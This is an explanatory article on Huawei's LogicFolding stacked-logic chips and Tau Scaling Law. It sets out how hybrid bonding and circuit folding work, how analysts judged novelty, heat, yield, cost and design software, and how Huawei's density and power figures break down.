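# Heat, yield and cost in Huawei's LogicFolding chips: what analysts said and how their doubts have held up

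## What Huawei announced and how a stacked chip works

On 25 May 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei said that by 2031 its high-end chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre manufacturing process. Transistors are the switches that make up a chip's circuits, and a chip with more of them in the same area can generally do more work. Huawei cannot buy the machines that its rivals use to print the smallest transistors. Its alternative, which it calls LogicFolding, is to split a chip's circuits across two or more stacked layers of silicon so that signals travel shorter distances.

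He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business (He is her family name), presented the plan at the IEEE's International Symposium on Circuits and Systems in Shanghai. In its statement on the speech, Huawei (2026) promised that the first LogicFolding chips would be Kirin phone processors, due in autumn. It kept to that schedule, showing the Kirin 9050 Pro inside a new folding phone on 7 September, according to People's Daily's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Huawei calls the chip "Kirin 2026" in its technical papers.

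Huawei's target for 2031 is a density "equivalent to" 1.4 nanometres. KrASIA read this more carefully than some other outlets, explaining that Huawei aims to reach comparable density through design and need not manufacture at 1.4 nanometres. A stack can hold as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as a finer process does, even if each transistor is larger, though analysts dispute whether that is a fair way to count. Some coverage, including Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presented the target as a promise to make 1.4-nanometre chips.

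### Why Huawei wants this route

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A Reuters story in The Standard (2026) says that China has been barred from importing these machines since 2019. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that export bans have kept EUV out of China since the technology was introduced, and that ASML is allowed to sell Chinese customers only older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 nanometres.

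SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, compensates for the longer wavelength with multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer of a chip several times, now apparently up to four. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a physical examination of Huawei's Kirin 9030, found that SMIC made the chip with N+3, a denser version of its 7-nanometre-class process. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that N+3 has similar logic density to N6, a process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, but needs far more aggressive multi-patterning and does not match N6 on maturity or cost. SMIC can therefore still shrink transistors, but each step costs it more than it costs a foundry with EUV.

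TSMC, the industry leader, plans to start production of A14, its 1.4-nanometre-class process, in 2028, and of a slightly denser successor a year later (TSMC, 2026). If both companies keep to their plans, Huawei will match A14's density in 2031, three years after TSMC. In May, Bloomberg put the gap between them at about five years, so Huawei is promising to narrow it. But TSMC also plans to offer A14 dies bonded on top of other A14 dies from 2029, which a comparison of Huawei's stack with a single TSMC layer leaves out.

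He Tingbo told China's People's Daily that the whole industry will reach a physical limit within a decade and that the restrictions only made Huawei reach it first. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but chipmakers without its supply problem are also turning to stacking.

### The Tau Scaling Law

The speech put LogicFolding inside a broader proposal, the Tau Scaling Law. For decades the industry has measured progress by transistor size, following Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Huawei proposes to measure it by the time signals take, written τ (tau). In a wire, Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) explains, that time constant is

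τ = R × C

where R is the wire's electrical resistance and C its capacitance, the charge it takes to raise the wire's voltage by a given amount. A signal arrives only once the wire has charged, so a wire with high resistance and high capacitance is slow.

*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He's paper accompanying the speech, extends τ from single transistors to circuits, whole chips and data centres. It also sets a rule that each generation divides τ by a factor α. Based on Huawei's production experience, the paper puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones and as high as 10 for AI systems. At 1.3 a year, delays would fall to about 27 percent of today's in five years. The "law" is a company's target and a way of organising its engineering, and nothing in physics guarantees the rate. The case for the first chip rests on what LogicFolding physically does.

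### What is inside the stack

A factory prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. In an ordinary chip, the transistors lie in one thin sheet, called an active layer, at the surface of the die, with levels of copper wiring above them. Kirin 2026 has two active layers, each on its own die.

A hybrid bond holds the two dies together and connects their circuits. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes how factories make one. They polish both surfaces until they vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, leaving the copper pads a few nanometres below the surrounding insulating material. When the surfaces touch, their insulating material sticks together. Heating to between 200 and 300 °C then makes the copper expand until facing pads meet and fuse without solder. A single particle smaller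 than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) can hold the surfaces apart across many pads.

The bond's usefulness for splitting logic depends on its pitch, the distance from one copper pad to the next. On a square grid, the number of connections in a given area grows with the inverse square of the pitch, so a small reduction in pitch adds many connections. The table shows the calculated number of connections for pitches that Tom's Hardware and Huawei report.

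| Bond pitch | Where it appears | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 9 μm | AMD's stacked cache | about 12,000 |
| 6 μm | TSMC, 2025 | about 28,000 |
| 4.5 μm | TSMC, planned by 2029 | about 49,000 |
| 1.5 μm | Kirin 2026 | about 444,000 |
| 0.72 μm | Huawei, planned within three years | about 1.9 million |

Huawei chose its pad spacing to suit the chip's wiring. The topmost copper wires on a typical die are 0.72 micrometres apart. If the pads are much further apart than the wires, signals have to spread out sideways to reach a pad and come back together on the other side, and the detour cancels the benefit of stacking. He's paper recommends a ratio of pad spacing to wire spacing below 3, and Kirin 2026 has a ratio of about 2.1. A later paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), reports 50 million vertical connections in the chip, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals.

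To align pads this small, Huawei uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, joining whole wafers and then cutting them up. Placing dies one by one on a wafer is less precise, and the tools for it may be harder for a Chinese company to buy. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, says in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control exports of die-placing equipment, while wafer-to-wafer machines remain easier to get. However, wafer-to-wafer bonding doesn't let a factory sort out bad dies before it bonds them.

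The last part is the through-silicon via (TSV), a metal connection that runs vertically through the silicon of a die. When two dies are bonded face to face, their wiring is in the middle and bare silicon is on both outsides, so power and outside signals enter through TSVs. TSVs are bulkier than bonds, and each needs a margin around it that stays free of transistors, so they are a poor substitute for bonds between the layers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap* cites figures from the chip designer Broadcom of about 1,500 signals per square millimetre for a stack that communicates through TSVs, compared with 14,000 for one bonded face to face.

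### How folding shortens a wire

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. Between ticks, signals must pass through chains of logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation) and the wires connecting them. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can run.

A square block of logic one millimetre on each side can have its circuits split into two equal halves and stacked. Each layer then needs only half the area, so its sides shrink to about 0.71 millimetres. A wire that crossed the whole block becomes 29 percent shorter, though it may need an added vertical connection of a few micrometres. Resistance and capacitance both grow with length, so the τ of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, and here it falls by half. The saving on a real chip is smaller because designers already break up long wires with amplifiers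 called buffers, which keep delay roughly proportional to length. But shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves power.

According to He's May paper, folding one representative core cut its wire length by about 30 percent, close to the reduction expected from the geometry alone, and cut the number of buffers in its clock network by more than half. The transistors switch no faster than before, which helps explain why the chip's top speed rose by a much smaller percentage than wire length fell.

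Every bond and TSV adds some resistance and capacitance, and He's paper acknowledges that designers should fold a circuit only where shorter wires save more time than the vertical connections add. It says phone processors' critical paths and memory meet that condition today. Huawei folded only selected critical paths in Kirin 2026 and calls the design "deliberately conservative".

### How this differs from stacking finished blocks

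Stacked chips predate LogicFolding. AMD, an American processor company, sells processors with an extra die of cache, which is fast memory located close to the processor cores. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Unveils More Ryzen 3D Packaging and V-Cache Details at Hot Chips* described the first version in 2021, in which TSMC bonds a 64-megabyte cache die onto a processor die with connections at a pitch of 9 micrometres. Each die is a complete block. The connection between the dies is short, but stacking them doesn't shorten the wires inside the processor cores.

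TSMC sells the underlying technique as SoIC, which it describes as combining "known good dies", meaning dies that have already passed their tests. These dies can differ in size and manufacturing process. TSMC also offers a wafer-on-wafer version, which it recommends for dies of equal size and for high-yield processes. The yield condition is awkward for Huawei because its foundry uses multi-patterning, which is difficult.

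A designer who stacks finished blocks can put the hottest one next to the cooler. AMD, for example, now puts the cache underneath so that the hot processor cores touch the cooler. When a designer instead splits one busy block across two layers, both layers are hot and only one can be next to the cooler. Broadcom and Fujitsu, which are building a stacked server processor, chose to put logic on top of cache rather than on more logic because of the heat.

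Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, told Reuters that LogicFolding goes further than common stacking because it divides the critical paths between layers. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Global Semi Research, 2026) describes this as folding "cell-to-cell" rather than stacking die to die, where a cell is a ready-made building block such as a single gate. AMD had already listed the idea of splitting and slicing circuits across layers as a distant possibility in a 2021 presentation, and named heat as one of the obstacles. Folding also requires design software that can treat two dies as one continuous circuit, which today's tools do not do adequately, according to He's paper. How far the first chip goes in this direction is uncertain, because a teardown found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die, as Downing reported in October in *Qualcomm will license patents behind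 Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026).

### The figures Huawei gave in May

Huawei compared Kirin 2026 with its flat predecessor. Density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, which Huawei calls a 55 percent increase, though it is closer to 54. The peak clock speed of the performance core, the part of the processor that handles the most demanding single tasks, rose by nearly 13 percent, from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz. The core's power efficiency improved by 41 percent. Huawei attributes all these gains to the new arrangement, with no change in the underlying manufacturing process.

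The papers define the 41 percent figure differently. The May paper called it a gain in efficiency, or work per unit of energy. The abstract of He's July version, *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems*, calls it a reduction in power at equal performance, which is equivalent to a 69 percent gain in efficiency. A 41 percent gain in efficiency would reduce power by only 29 percent for the same work. He's September paper also uses the stronger version. In both versions, the figure applies to one type of core, although the Reuters story applied it to the whole chip.

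Huawei published no production yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) and no cost comparison with these figures, as Reuters noted at the time. The May paper lists "~100% with smart redundancy" among its specifications for bonds and TSVs, where spare connections can take over from failed ones. This is not a chip yield, because a chip can fail even when its bonds work. On cost, Huawei offered only He Tingbo's assurance in the speech that the solution was "feasible and affordable", as reported in the AFP story in TechCentral.ie's *Huawei touts new chipmaking technology to sidestep US restrictions* (2026). She also acknowledged overheating as an obstacle. How hard a chip is to cool depends largely on its power density, the power it draws per unit of its footprint.

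Judging the claim therefore requires knowing whether two working layers in one footprint run too hot, how many finished stacks work, and how much a good one costs compared with a flat chip with smaller transistors. It also requires deciding how much Huawei's record under sanctions should count in its favour, and whether success with one phone chip makes the 2031 target more likely.

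## What analysts said in the first weeks

Within days of the speech, financial analysts, market researchers and a rival chief executive had commented on LogicFolding. Many of them were answering different questions, although the title of one Taiwanese article on the reaction, DIGITIMES's *Global chip experts split over China's post-Moore push*, describes them as divided. Some discussed whether the idea was new, some whether a processor built this way could work, and some whether a factory could make it in volume at a profit. News stories often merged these questions, so a remark about novelty could read as a doubt about the engineering.

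Several of the best-known comments come from one Reuters story of 29 May by Baptista and Pan, which other outlets reprinted. The story summarises a note from analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein. It also quotes Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, and Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) and was speaking on a panel about the Tau Scaling Law. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, spoke to reporters in Taipei on 28 May. G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, wrote about the speech in his newsletter, the Chip Insider, and TechInsights released a heavily cut summary as *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026).

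Two of the more favourable assessments call for some caution. Brendan Burke, who leads semiconductor research at the advisory firm Futurum, wrote the firm's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership of Intel* with the help of AI tools, according to a declaration below the text. PhoneArena's *U.S. chip scientist says Huawei's plan to make advanced node chips* quotes a single word from Andrew Kahng, a chip scientist at the University of California San Diego, and does not say where he said it.

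The table shows which questions each of them addressed. A dash means that the published remarks do not cover the question.

| Who | Is the idea new? | Can it work? | Can it be made in volume at a profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | — | Overheating is a risk | Yield and cost are barriers |
| Lian Jye Su, Omdia | — | Nothing to verify yet | Nothing to verify yet |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | New for Huawei, old for TSMC | Yes | — |
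| G. Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights | No | Heat has held it back | Cost has held it back |
| Andrew Kahng, UC San Diego | — | "Viable" | — |
| Brendan Burke, Futurum | The fine bond pitch is | Promising, but the design tools are immature | Unproven |
| Handel Jones, IBS | — | It needs new design software | — |

### Whether the idea is new

Huang called LogicFolding a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which he said had been stacking dies for almost ten years. Other accounts of the same appearance make him sound warmer. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that he also called it "a very good technology". TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jensen Huang Calls Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law a Breakthrough* (2026), citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, adds that he expected stacking and hybrid bonding to double, triple or even quadruple the number of transistors without shrinking them. Huang's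 point was that TSMC is ahead, and none of these accounts has him doubting that the chip will work. Even so, All About Industries presented him as the expert who deflated an "overhyped Tau balloon".

Huang has a commercial interest in this debate. Nvidia's AI chips depend on TSMC's packaging, so when he praises stacking he is also praising something his company buys. Nvidia also competes with Huawei in China, where Huang has said Nvidia's share of the market for high-end AI chips fell from 95 percent to almost zero. TSMC has an interest too. Its executives also said the technique was long-standing industry practice, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

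Hutcheson was blunter, saying Huawei had "simply rebranded advanced packaging", the industry's term for joining several dies closely in one unit. He added that even putting logic on top of logic was not new, and pointed to IBM and the Belgian research institute imec. Zhang (2026) also calls the announcement a rebranding in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law reframes packaging-led scaling as China’s post-sanctions roadmap*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, but describes packaging and joint optimisation as a credible way for China to make competitive products without the most advanced manufacturing.

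Huawei replied that critics had misunderstood what it was stacking. The Next Web's *Huawei's ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* reports that He Tingbo added to Liao Heng's point about divided critical paths by saying that ordinary 3D stacking joins prefabricated chips, whereas LogicFolding redesigns the inside of a single chip. The difference is real and answers the comparison with stacked cache, but the idea did not originate with Huawei, since AMD had sketched it in 2021.

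Huawei has a stronger claim to novelty in the execution. Ian Cutress, an independent semiconductor analyst, said on his podcast that splitting logic between layers had been on company roadmaps "forever", but that bonding logic to logic at a pitch of about 2 micrometres would put Huawei well ahead of the market. Burke similarly considered the 1.5-micrometre pitch more aggressive than anything TSMC or Intel had demonstrated in volume production. He added that Huawei has to make the bond work only in selected parts of one chip that it controls completely, while TSMC and Intel have to satisfy dozens of customers with different needs.

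Headlines could also misrepresent an analyst's position, as happened with Cutress. Zafar's Wccftech article, *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore’s Law*, reported his remarks under a headline saying that a top analyst "isn't buying it". In the podcast, Cutress objected to Huawei's grand presentation, its way of counting density, and the assumption that the company could easily move from a demonstration to mass production, but he said the problem with the story was not that it was unbelievable.

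LogicFolding's novelty is relevant to whether Huawei deserves credit for a new "law" of chip progress, but much less so to whether the chips will be any good. TSMC's years of experience count slightly in Huawei's favour, since they show that hybrid bonding can work in commercial products.

### What the density figure measures

Some of the sharpest criticism was about how Huawei measured density. Manoj Sukumaran, another Omdia analyst, told The Register (2026) that "14 angstrom equivalent" (1.4 nanometres) was not a claim about a manufacturing process. He said Huawei was stuck at 7 nanometres, and that bonding one logic die on top of another raised the density without making any transistor smaller. Cutress compared the chip to a three-bedroom bungalow that gains a second floor with three more bedrooms. Huawei measures density as a city planner would, by the number of bedrooms on the plot,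 which has doubled. The rest of the industry, according to Cutress, measures it as a builder would, by the number of bedrooms on each floor, which has not changed.

Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting found a second problem, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). Wu says that Huawei's formula uses a higher coefficient than the industry's standard one, which inflates the result by 35.7 percent. Removing the inflation reduces the density of Kirin 2026 from 238 million transistors per square millimetre to

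238 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 175 million.

If Huawei used the same formula for the earlier chip, that chip's density also falls, from 155 million to about 114 million, and the gain between the two chips is still about 54 percent. Wu's correction does affect comparisons with other companies. Kirin 2026 appears to match Intel's advanced 18A process at 238 million, as several outlets reported, but not at 175 million.

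### Whether it can work

Bernstein's analysts made the most widely repeated technical objection, which was that stacking layers puts more transistors in the same area but also concentrates the power they draw, so the chip may overheat. Reuters' summary of their note gives no temperatures or wattages. The Shanghai research firm ICwise said that folding circuits into several active layers raises heat density five to ten times, according to The Next Web. That increase is hard to reconcile with a two-layer chip, because halving a chip's footprint at the same total power only doubles its average power density. ICwise may have had taller stacks or small hot spots in mind.

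Huawei's He Tingbo acknowledged that the approach would need better ways to manage heat in everything from smartphones to large AI data centres. The disagreement was over how serious the heat problem would be, and nobody outside Huawei had a chip to test in May and June.

Su told Reuters that nothing concrete could yet be independently verified or compared with rival products. Huawei had compared its new chip only with its own older one, so buyers could not use the 41 percent improvement to judge how the new chip performs against a TSMC-made rival. Su's comment left open whether the chip would succeed or fail.

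Kahng's "viable" is the most positive assessment from an academic in these weeks. He researches automated chip layout design, which is close to the hardest part of folding a circuit, so his opinion deserves attention. But it is hard to know how much weight to give it, because he might have meant that stacked logic is physically possible, that Huawei can build it, or that Huawei can reach its target by 2031. PhoneArena applies the word to the whole plan. Without his reasoning, his comment can't settle a dispute about heat or yield.

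Burke, whose view was favourable, argued that once a chip has enough transistors, adding more brings smaller gains because moving data within and between chips becomes the bottleneck, so shortening the paths becomes more valuable. He called the Tau Scaling Law the most coherent framework yet proposed for progress after Moore's Law, because it gives designers of transistors, circuits and whole systems the same quantity to reduce. He also considered a 55 percent rise in density significant given that the manufacturing process had not changed.

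All the performance figures in Burke's argument come from Huawei, and the first item on his list of things to watch is whether outsiders confirm them. He and Su so had much the same evidence. Burke thought the reasoning behind the design justified cautious optimism before any tests, while Su discussed only what was missing. Burke also expected TSMC and Intel to keep their lead in manufacturing processes throughout his forecast period.

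Other comments explained Huawei's strategy without judging whether it would succeed. Huang Leping, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities, told China Daily (2026) that Huawei was using architecture to make up for the manufacturing equipment it lacks. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst of semiconductor policy, said that the company seemed to be reaching the limits of shrinking and was relying more on stacking. WIRED's *Huawei's ‘Chip Queen’ Throws Down the Gauntlet* introduces his comment by noting that not everyone thinks the plan is viable. But his comment, as reported there, only explains why Huawei chose stacking, which could still succeed even if Huawei chose it out of necessity.

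Some supporters relied on Huawei's statement that it had mass-produced 381 chips under the Tau Scaling Law in six years. Towson concluded in *3 Things Everyone Is Getting Wrong About Huawei’s Tau (τ) Scaling Law* that the company had probably tested the folded architecture on hundreds of small, low-power chips and already knew its defect rates. But Huawei says the autumn Kirin is the first chip to use LogicFolding. The Tau Scaling Law covers many ways of reducing delay, and most don't involve stacking. The 381 chips are evidence that Huawei can design and ship products under sanctions, but they provide little evidence of how hot folded processors get or what share of them work.

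### The missing design software

A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. It turns a description of what the chip should do into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. Jones said on the panel that optimising a whole system for time, rather than a chip for area, would "dramatically change the capability requirements" for companies that make this software. He was describing work the industry would have to do, and did not say it would fail.

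When the software places gates, one of its main aims is to keep the wires short. A common estimate of the wire needed to connect a group of gates is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them:

length ≈ (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

Here x and y are the gates' positions on the die. The software adds up this estimate for every connected group and moves gates to reduce the total, without crowding too many into one spot. On a stacked chip it also has to choose a layer for each gate, and each connection between layers uses up a bond.

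Conventional software makes this choice early, assigning whole modules (large blocks of circuitry) to one die or the other before laying out each die separately with tools made for flat chips. Researchers at Peking University call this "pseudo-3D" design. If two connected gates in the same module are 300 micrometres apart, the software can move them closer only within their own die, where other gates may be in the way. A "true 3D" tool could place one directly above the other and replace the long wire with a bond. But if both gates switch often, stacking them puts two heat sources in one place, so the tool must account for temperature when placing them.

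Two days after the speech, Peking University announced prototype chip-design software that treats the whole stack as one design. The software no longer ties modules to a fixed die, and it accounts for wiring between dies and vertical paths for heat, according to TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026). In early tests on open-source chip designs, the researchers reported 30 percent less total wire than with conventional software, along with better performance and heat management.

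How much the 30 percent reduction matters depends on what it was measured against. Folding a block in half saves about 29 percent through geometry alone, so a 30 percent reduction from flat layouts would show that the tool can fold a circuit, but not that it does so better than existing methods. The same reduction from stacks laid out by pseudo-3D software would be a large improvement. News reports described the baseline only as conventional software, which could mean either.

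Even a very good prototype is far from something a chipmaker can use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* explains that commercial tools take years to develop, need detailed data about the foundry's process, and earn engineers' trust over thousands of finished designs. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell software for 3D chips, but it combines separate dies and does not split one circuit between layers. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean and Primarius have made progress with particular steps, yet none has a complete set of tools for advanced digital chips that can compete with the Western ones. Empyrean recently released Argus, a program for 3D chips, but it does physical verification, which means checking a finished layout, and does not work out where to put the gates.

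Huawei is also vulnerable to US export controls on chip-design (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA have more than 80 percent of the Chinese EDA market, and in 2025 the United States restricted exports of this software, then lifted the restrictions as part of a trade deal. Burke thought that folding would need software built with broad participation from the industry, which export controls make harder. Hutcheson considered the progress of China's EDA companies the biggest unknown in the announcement, but thought they could become "a major disruptive force".

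Huawei's chief architect said that a complete set of tools "could take several years", according to CGTN. The company still designed Kirin 2026, in which it folded only selected critical paths. The shortage of software limits how much of a chip engineers can fold and how well, so it is a more serious obstacle to the 2031 target, which requires much more aggressive folding, than it was to the first phone chip.

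### Whether factories can make it at a profit

Bernstein also objected that yields and costs would be a barrier to adoption. A stack needs good silicon in every layer, so its chance of working is the product of each layer's chance. Cutress said that a company can bond two dies once in a laboratory, but that doing it ten million times in a factory is harder. Burke agreed that making a fine-pitch bond across a complete chip, at a commercial yield, is harder than making the same bond on a test structure.

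He Tingbo said Kirin 2026 was already yielding slightly better than its predecessor, according to the digest of Caixin's June article. If so, stacking had not badly hurt yield. But she gave no percentage for either chip, so the yields could be good or poor. ICwise warned that commercially viable yields would be extremely difficult to achieve with three or four active layers. Kirin 2026 has two, so both claims could be true.

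Hutcheson wrote that ideas for stacking logic had been around for five decades but had been little used because of cost and heat. One example is Intel's stacked processor Lakefield, which appeared in only two consumer products and had left the market by 2021. Caixin's digest attributes its failure to heat and cost. AMD's stacked cache has done better, and Intel now widely uses its Foveros stacking technology. These successes show that customers will pay for some kinds of stacked chip, but they are weaker evidence for LogicFolding because adding a cache die is easier than dividing a processor's busiest circuits between two layers.

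The historical argument is also weaker for Huawei because it lacks an option that chipmakers had for most of those fifty years. They could get more transistors by moving to a finer manufacturing process, so stacking had to be more attractive than that. Cutress similarly said that Huawei had turned to stacking much earlier than its competitors because it lacked access to advanced manufacturing. A method that was too expensive for Intel in 2021 could still be Huawei's best choice in 2026, even if each chip costs more than a comparable one from TSMC.

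Phelix Lee, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, said other companies might struggle to copy the approach because Huawei is so vertically integrated. Huawei designs the processor and also sells the phone that contains it. It can therefore accept an expensive chip if the phone still makes money, whereas a company that sells only chips has to recover the cost from the chip itself.

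## Whether stacked logic overheats

Almost all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat. If the heat cannot escape fast enough, the chip gets hotter until it slows down to prevent damage, which engineers call throttling. In practice, then, the heat objection is about how long a folded phone chip can sustain its advertised performance.

Bernstein objected that stacking concentrates power. Towson, in an article that Huawei paid for, adds that most of the heat still leaves through the same flat surface at the top and that extra layers make it harder for heat to escape from the deeper ones. TechSoda listed heat first among five challenges in manufacturing logic stacked on logic.

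### Why a second layer is harder to cool

Power density is power divided by footprint, so folding a block into half its area doubles it unless the block also draws less power.

Heat limits a phone's processor in two ways. The casing can release only a few watts before it becomes uncomfortable to hold, which limits the processor's total power however its transistors are arranged. The transistors also have a maximum safe temperature, and their arrangement affects whether they reach it, because a small area that draws a lot of power gets much hotter than its surroundings. Folding a block without reducing its power makes the hottest transistors hotter, but doesn't add to the heat the casing must release.

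A phone chip can reach its cooling limit in one spot while its average power density stays far below that limit. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on photographs of the opened chip, gives the area of each Kirin 9050 Pro die as about 121 square millimetres. Five watts spread evenly over that area would be only about 0.04 watts per square millimetre. The limit of conventional passive cooling is about 1 watt per square millimetre, according to 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer. But processors don't spread their power evenly, and a single busy core drawing 2 watts over 2 square millimetres would reach that limit.

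The buried layer has a further problem. In a stack bonded face to face, its heat has to cross the wiring of both dies, the bond between them and the silicon of the outer die before it reaches the cooler. Silicon conducts heat well, but the insulating material around the copper wires conducts it about a hundred times less well. If R_out is the thermal resistance between the outer layer and the surroundings, in degrees per watt, and R_between is the resistance between the two layers, then roughly:

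outer layer's temperature = surroundings + (P_outer + P_buried) × R_out

buried layer's temperature = outer layer's temperature + P_buried × R_between

The first equation includes both layers' power because all the heat leaves by the same route. The second adds a penalty that applies only to the buried layer.

Some assumed but plausible values give an idea of its size. Suppose a buried block produces 1 watt per square millimetre, and its heat has to cross 10 micrometres of mixed copper and insulation that conducts 2 watts per metre per degree. The temperature difference across that barrier is

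1,000,000 W/m² × 0.00001 m ÷ 2 W/(m·K) = 5 °C.

Five degrees is manageable in many designs, but it would use up a meaningful part of the margin in a chip already close to its temperature limit. The larger danger is usually the combined heat from the two layers, which has to escape by the same path.

That danger is greatest where two busy blocks sit one above the other. If each produces 1 watt per square millimetre, the silicon between them and the cooler has to carry 2 watts per square millimetre. If the designer moves one block aside, the total power stays the same, but each patch of silicon carries only 1 watt per square millimetre and the hot spot is much cooler.

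Manufacturing can make hot spots worse. In an ordinary chip, the thick silicon behind the transistors carries heat sideways as well as outwards, which evens out the temperature. 经济观察报 reports that the bonding process grinds away a die's silicon until little more than the transistors and their wiring remains. This shortens the heat's path outwards but leaves less silicon to spread it sideways.

Transistors also leak a little current even when they are not switching, and they leak more as they warm up. The leakage produces more heat, which increases the leakage again. A chip predicted to run slightly too hot can therefore get considerably hotter in use unless it slows down.

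### How folding could reduce the power

Huawei does not dispute this physics, but says folding reduces power enough to compensate. He made the case in the September paper, whose abstract compares a chip to a commuter who spends more energy on the journey (moving data along wires) than at the desk (computation).

Most of a processor's power goes into charging and discharging wires and transistors as signals change. Engineers call this dynamic power:

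dynamic power ∝ C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance the chip charges each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. In *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*, a detailed account of the paper on a Chinese financial news site, 李 says that dynamic power makes up about 90 percent of total power in typical smartphone use. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage alone by 10 percent cuts dynamic power by 19 percent.

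Folding lowers C directly, because shorter wires have less capacitance. He reports that wires in a typical core became about 20 percent shorter, and that some on critical paths shrank by up to 70 percent. In one module, the wiring that distributes the clock signal shrank by 28 percent and the number of clock buffers fell from 43,600 to 19,000. The 20 percent figure is lower than the 30 percent in the May paper, which described one representative core.

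Shorter wires alone cannot explain the savings that Huawei reports. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), the paper says moving data uses more than 80 percent of the energy in a module of the chip. If the energy of moving data fell in proportion to wire length, a 20 percent reduction would save

0.80 × 0.20 = 16 percent.

Huawei claims much more than that: 41 percent for the CPU's performance core, 58 percent for the graphics processor (GPU) and 66 percent for the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models. All three figures compare the new chip with the old one at equal performance.

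Most of the rest comes from lower voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so lowering a flat chip's voltage also means lowering its clock speed. On a folded chip, signals arrive early because they travel a shorter distance. Designers can use the spare time to raise the clock speed or to allow for slower transistors at a lower voltage.

The performance core shows how much voltage contributes. In July, Huawei reported that the core needed 0.9 volts to match the performance that its predecessor reached at 1.1 volts. The voltage change by itself would reduce dynamic power to

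(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.67

of the old value, a 33 percent cut. Huawei measured 0.59, so other changes account for only a further 12 percent. 李 adds that the core's clock ran 9 percent slower in the September comparison. If both papers describe the same test, the slower clock explains most of that remainder, leaving about 3 percent for everything else.

A core that delivers equal performance with a 9 percent slower clock must do about 10 percent more work per clock cycle. Folding may have helped, for example by bringing the core's memory closer, but designers can also increase the work a flat core does per cycle. The 41 percent cut therefore does not show how much stacking contributed.

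### Why the NPU gained most

The NPU is Huawei's most impressive example. It delivers the same 29 trillion operations per second (TOPS) as the old one with a clock 63 percent slower and a voltage of 0.55 instead of 0.85 volts. If the NPU had the same circuits as before, the formula predicts that its power would fall to

(0.55 ÷ 0.85)² × 0.37 ≈ 0.155

of the old value, a reduction of about 85 percent. The reported reduction is 66 percent, which leaves 0.34 of the old power. The new NPU therefore charges about 0.34 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 2.2 times as much capacitance per tick.

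The reason is that Huawei added circuits. The old NPU had one large core and two smaller ones, while the new one has four large cores, according to Zhou's *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically* (2026). Many cores running slowly can do the same work as a few running fast, and they need less voltage. AI calculations suit this approach because they divide easily into parts that run at the same time. Folding made room for the extra cores, He argues.

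Graphics work also divides well. The GPU matched its predecessor's 61 frames per second while running at about 0.2 volts less. CPU work is harder to divide because much of it has to wait for earlier steps, so adding cores helps less. He expects CPU folding to need another three to five years of design and software work.

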